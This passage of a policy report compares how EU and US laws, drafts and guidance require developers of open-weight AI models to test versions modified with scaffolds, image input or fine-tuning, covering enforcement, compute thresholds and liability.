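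### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the list had no Chinese developers. The Code's detailed provisions on scaffolds and safety margins therefore did not bind several of the companies that publish the largest open models. The Act still applies to those companies, and the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's.

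Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, a signatory, described in July 2026 how its safety and security work fits the Code.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed parts of the Act in 2026. It postponed some duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists a new ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

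The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

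According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

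By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these reported steps concerned an outsider's change to an open-weight model, so the Commission has not yet shown publicly how it interprets the Code on retrofits.

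A recall would also achieve much less for an open-weight model, since it wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Questions from the AI Office about image input or scaffolds are therefore most useful before release, when it receives the developer's notification.

The Office may lack the staff to ask every developer. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100. Uuk also reports that civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter to EU leaders, objecting that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

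A developer's tests of modified versions are easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the AI Office can download the weights, add a scaffold or an image encoder, and compare its own results with the developer's report.

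## United States guidance and law

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act. Only a few states have binding rules on frontier models, and the federal texts are voluntary guidance, advice to the president, or bills that Congress has not passed. American officials and legislators wrote about modified models before the EU published its Code of Practice, and some of their wording is more direct than the Code's. The most direct wording is in a California bill that never became law.

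### A definition that included easy modifications

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. Some of its main safety provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models". NIST's second draft on misuse risk reprints the order's definition of the term. The model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

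If the example model were harmless as shipped but dangerous with a code terminal, it would fit the definition, because almost any programmer can add one. If it became dangerous only with image input, its developer could argue that training a connector isn't easy, even at $500. Further pretraining, at a cost of $19 million, clearly isn't easy.

To apply this definition honestly, a developer would have needed some idea of what its model could do after easy modifications. In practice, most developers could avoid finding out under the order. It required companies to report their red-team results to the government, but until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, that duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over five times the training compute of the example model. The definition also determined only which models the order covered, and didn't specify which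 configuration developers should test.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty ended with it.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA wrote its July 2024 report under the same order, after receiving 332 public comments. The report was advice to the president and was not binding. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act on it, possibly by restricting access to some models. The evidence could come from audits and disclosures, which could be compulsory if appropriate, and from research on downstream uses of models.

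NTIA noted that people can fine-tune open weights on new data, and can prune, merge or quantize them (store the numbers less precisely) without new data. These techniques all change the weights, unlike a scaffold. NTIA also warned that safeguards are less useful when adversaries can remove them.

NTIA also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. That lag depends on whether the government tests open models as shipped or with modifications. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities in January. An open model released in June scores 52 as shipped and 61 with a public scaffold, and no open model reaches 60 as shipped until the following January. The lag is twelve months for shipped models but five for modified ones, so an official who looked only at shipped models would overestimate the country's time to prepare by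 seven months.

Meta has shown the very large Muse Spark Open running on two desktop computers, which weakens NTIA's earlier expectation that large models would depend more on commercial data centres. NTIA expected that dependence to make legal tools such as takedown requests more useful against large models.

### NIST's draft guidance

The most detailed American text on how to test is NIST AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse that trade associations and advocacy groups criticised in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for testing AI, released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. The guidance is voluntary, and its practices are examples that developers can follow in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate.

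NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes NIST made after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidance for developers of open models, and added material for other companies in the supply chain. It also added appendices on evaluation methods, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological misuse. The AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

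The second draft's advice on release is softer. The first draft listed cancelling a release among the options for a developer that couldn't manage the risks, but the second mentions only modifying or delaying it. The second draft also suggests weighing the costs and benefits of planned safeguards, which partly addresses Jung's complaint that the first draft hardly mentioned benefits.

Practice 4.1, on capability tests before release, recommends that developers get the best performance they can by "adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". It also recommends testing the model during training, after training, and once it is part of a downstream system. A developer that followed this advice would test the example model with a scaffold. "Other means" could include an image encoder or a longer context, but the practice mentions neither, and a developer could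 reasonably read the phrase as covering only ways to get more out of the inputs a model already accepts.

The next recommendation in Practice 4.1 helps with modifications the developer doesn't build. If attackers could put more effort or resources into improving the model than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when it interprets the results, though the practice doesn't specify by how much. Suppose the example model scores 51 with a scaffold that two engineers built in two weeks, against a threshold of 60. Attackers will have much longer and can copy the best public scaffold available next year, so the developer shouldn't treat 51 as the most the model could score.

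Practice 4.2, on testing safeguards, addresses the same problem more concretely. If a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can give it extra access or divide a hard task into smaller ones. OpenAI did something similar when it gave gpt-oss a rough plan of attack. The practice also suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the weights, and testing the model without safeguards, the version that matters for an open-weight release.

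Practice 5.3 of the draft suggests a safety margin, partly because attackers may learn how to "misuse or augment the model after it is deployed". "Augment" is the draft's closest term for a retrofit. The margin should be larger when a risk is more severe or less certain, and both conditions can apply to a text-only model that might later be given image input for use in a biology laboratory.

The draft confusingly defines the margin as a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the actual risk of the deployment. A developer can't choose the actual risk, so the margin is best read in the usual sense, as a gap between measured and acceptable risk. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the draft gives no number, but unlike the Code, it only recommends that developers "consider" a margin.

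The draft also says that developers planning a model can use evidence from similar models, which it calls proxy models, to predict what theirs will be able to do. They should judge how uncertain the prediction is from the differences between the models. This advice applies before training. The draft still recommends testing the finished model, so it doesn't support using a proxy model in place of that test.

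People who adapt a model can also review the same practices for their own product, starting from what the original developer tells them. This would suit the hospital that adds an image encoder to read scans. The draft still leaves most of the work with the original developer.

### What happened to the draft

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules lists the draft's status since March 2025 as "processing consultation", in an entry titled *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calling the draft an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

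Neither source records a final version, a replacement or a withdrawal, so the draft's status is unclear. Developers can still follow it, but they can't assume it represents CAISI's current view. CAISI has tested several open-weight models itself but hasn't published rules on which modifications developers should test.

### State laws

California's SB 1047 would have come closest to requiring developers to test models with foreseeable modifications. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that explained in detail how its tests would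 assess the risks of such modifications.

That wording clearly includes scaffolds. It would also cover image input and longer context, since both change what a model can do. The bill called for reasonable care, not a test of every variant, so a developer could probably have relied on an estimate for an unlikely modification if it explained why.

SB 1047 would have covered few models, because the original training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. These thresholds exclude the example model and gpt-oss-120b. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and its lack of attention to where people would use them, not to testing modifications.

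California's next attempt, SB 53, became law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue over $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

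This definition gives regulators a fairly good argument that, if deploying a model with open weights means letting other people modify it, a risk assessment that ignores likely modifications leaves out part of the deployment. But the law focuses more on what developers must explain, publish and follow than on what they must test. A developer could describe an assessment of only the model as released and argue that it had complied.

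The duty to follow a published framework may matter more. Meta, for example, has promised to test with the "available" scaffolds and tools. If its largest models exceed the compute threshold, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach of that promise. A court might then have to decide what "available" means for open weights. The threat of penalties could also discourage companies from making specific promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

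SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of its own frontier model. The developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial. If the example model were large enough to be covered, its developer might have to publish a report when it added image input. An outsider who added the same encoder would not trigger that duty, as under Meta's framework.

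Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. For open-weight models, it would be useful to ask developers which modified versions their published risk assessments cover.

New York's legislature passed stronger wording in June 2025, in the RAISE Act. It would have required large developers to describe how their tests would establish whether people could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. Those phrases cover scaffolds and image encoders, and arguably longer context. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The June wording therefore shows what legislators were willing to pass, but it isn't a reliable guide to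 what developers must do when the law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This approach can reveal that a developer tested only the configuration it shipped, but it doesn't necessarily require the developer to test modified versions.

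### Voluntary federal reviews

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan describe in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Thirty days is longer than the InternVL project took to add image input to gpt-oss-20b, so reviewers might have time to build and test a simple modification. The review would be much less useful for an open-weight model if the developer published the weights before the review ended.

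Federal pressure has grown since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as effectively requiring approval before release. An informal approval process can stop a release, but outsiders may be unable to find out whether the reviewers considered modified versions of the model.

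### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan also released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that June. It would have required frontier developers to make disclosures and undergo third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

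Trahan's FRONTIER Act followed in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later "substantial modification". Adding a scaffold involves no training, so it contributes nothing to the count. For the example model to reach the threshold, somebody would have to add

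10^26 − 1.8 × 10^25 = 8.2 × 10^25 operations,

at a cost of about $170 million on the earlier assumptions.

If a model just below the threshold took 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train, an outsider who added 3 × 10^24, or about 3%, would take the total above 10^26. The outsider might then become a frontier developer even if the original developer was not one. That would depend on what counts as substantial, which a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to define. Under the EU's one-third criterion, a 3% addition would normally change nobody's status.

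All frontier developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model when they deploy it. Larger developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit, and the largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The summary doesn't mention testing models with modifications that outsiders might make, but the Commerce official could require it when setting minimum requirements for the frameworks.

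The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could support such a requirement. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a developer can foresee that somebody will add a search tool, the risk from the model using it seems to fall within the definition. The developer could argue that the tool caused the harm, but that argument would be hard to make if the model had planned the searches and combined the results.

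However, the definition counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". If help from an older open model counts as publicly available, a developer could discount dangers that have built up over several releases. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which covers only information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The narrower version is better for open weights because a developer can't use an earlier model to discount the dangers of a new one.

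The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Like a recall in the EU, such an order would achieve little once the weights were public, so the Secretary would need evidence about modified versions before the model was released.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws.

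### SAFE AI, MONITOR and a private draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

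Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, while the MONITOR bill would rely on independent organisations. Either system could work for open weights, since both involve a decision before release, but how much protection it provided would depend on whether the tests covered modified versions. Either kind of evaluator would need the weights to test versions with added image input or a longer context.

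SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With open weights, liability could depend on whether a heavily modified copy is still the developer's model. If an agent attacks a company's network, the original developer might blame the person who gave it access to a terminal, and that person might be anonymous.

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after the bill passes. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If open models don't fall further behind closed ones, developers could release open models that match today's strongest closed models well before then.

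A private draft by the policy writer Dean W. Ball has a clearer rule about responsibility. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights would count as the developer of the new version. The table compares this rule with SB 1047 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law.

| Text | Status | When an outsider becomes a developer |
|---|---|---|
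| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | After fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Depends on how the Commerce Department defines a substantial modification |
| Ball's statute | Private draft | After fine-tuning a model or substantially modifying its weights |

Under Ball's rule, a student who fine-tuned a small model would count as its developer, though other parts of a statute could exempt small models. Someone who connected a powerful model to a code terminal would not count as its developer, because the weights would stay the same. A connector trained on a frozen model is harder to classify because it adds new weights without changing the existing ones.

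SB 1047 dealt with this better. It also would not have made an outsider who added a scaffold a developer, but it would have required the original developer to explain how its tests assessed the risk of someone adding one.
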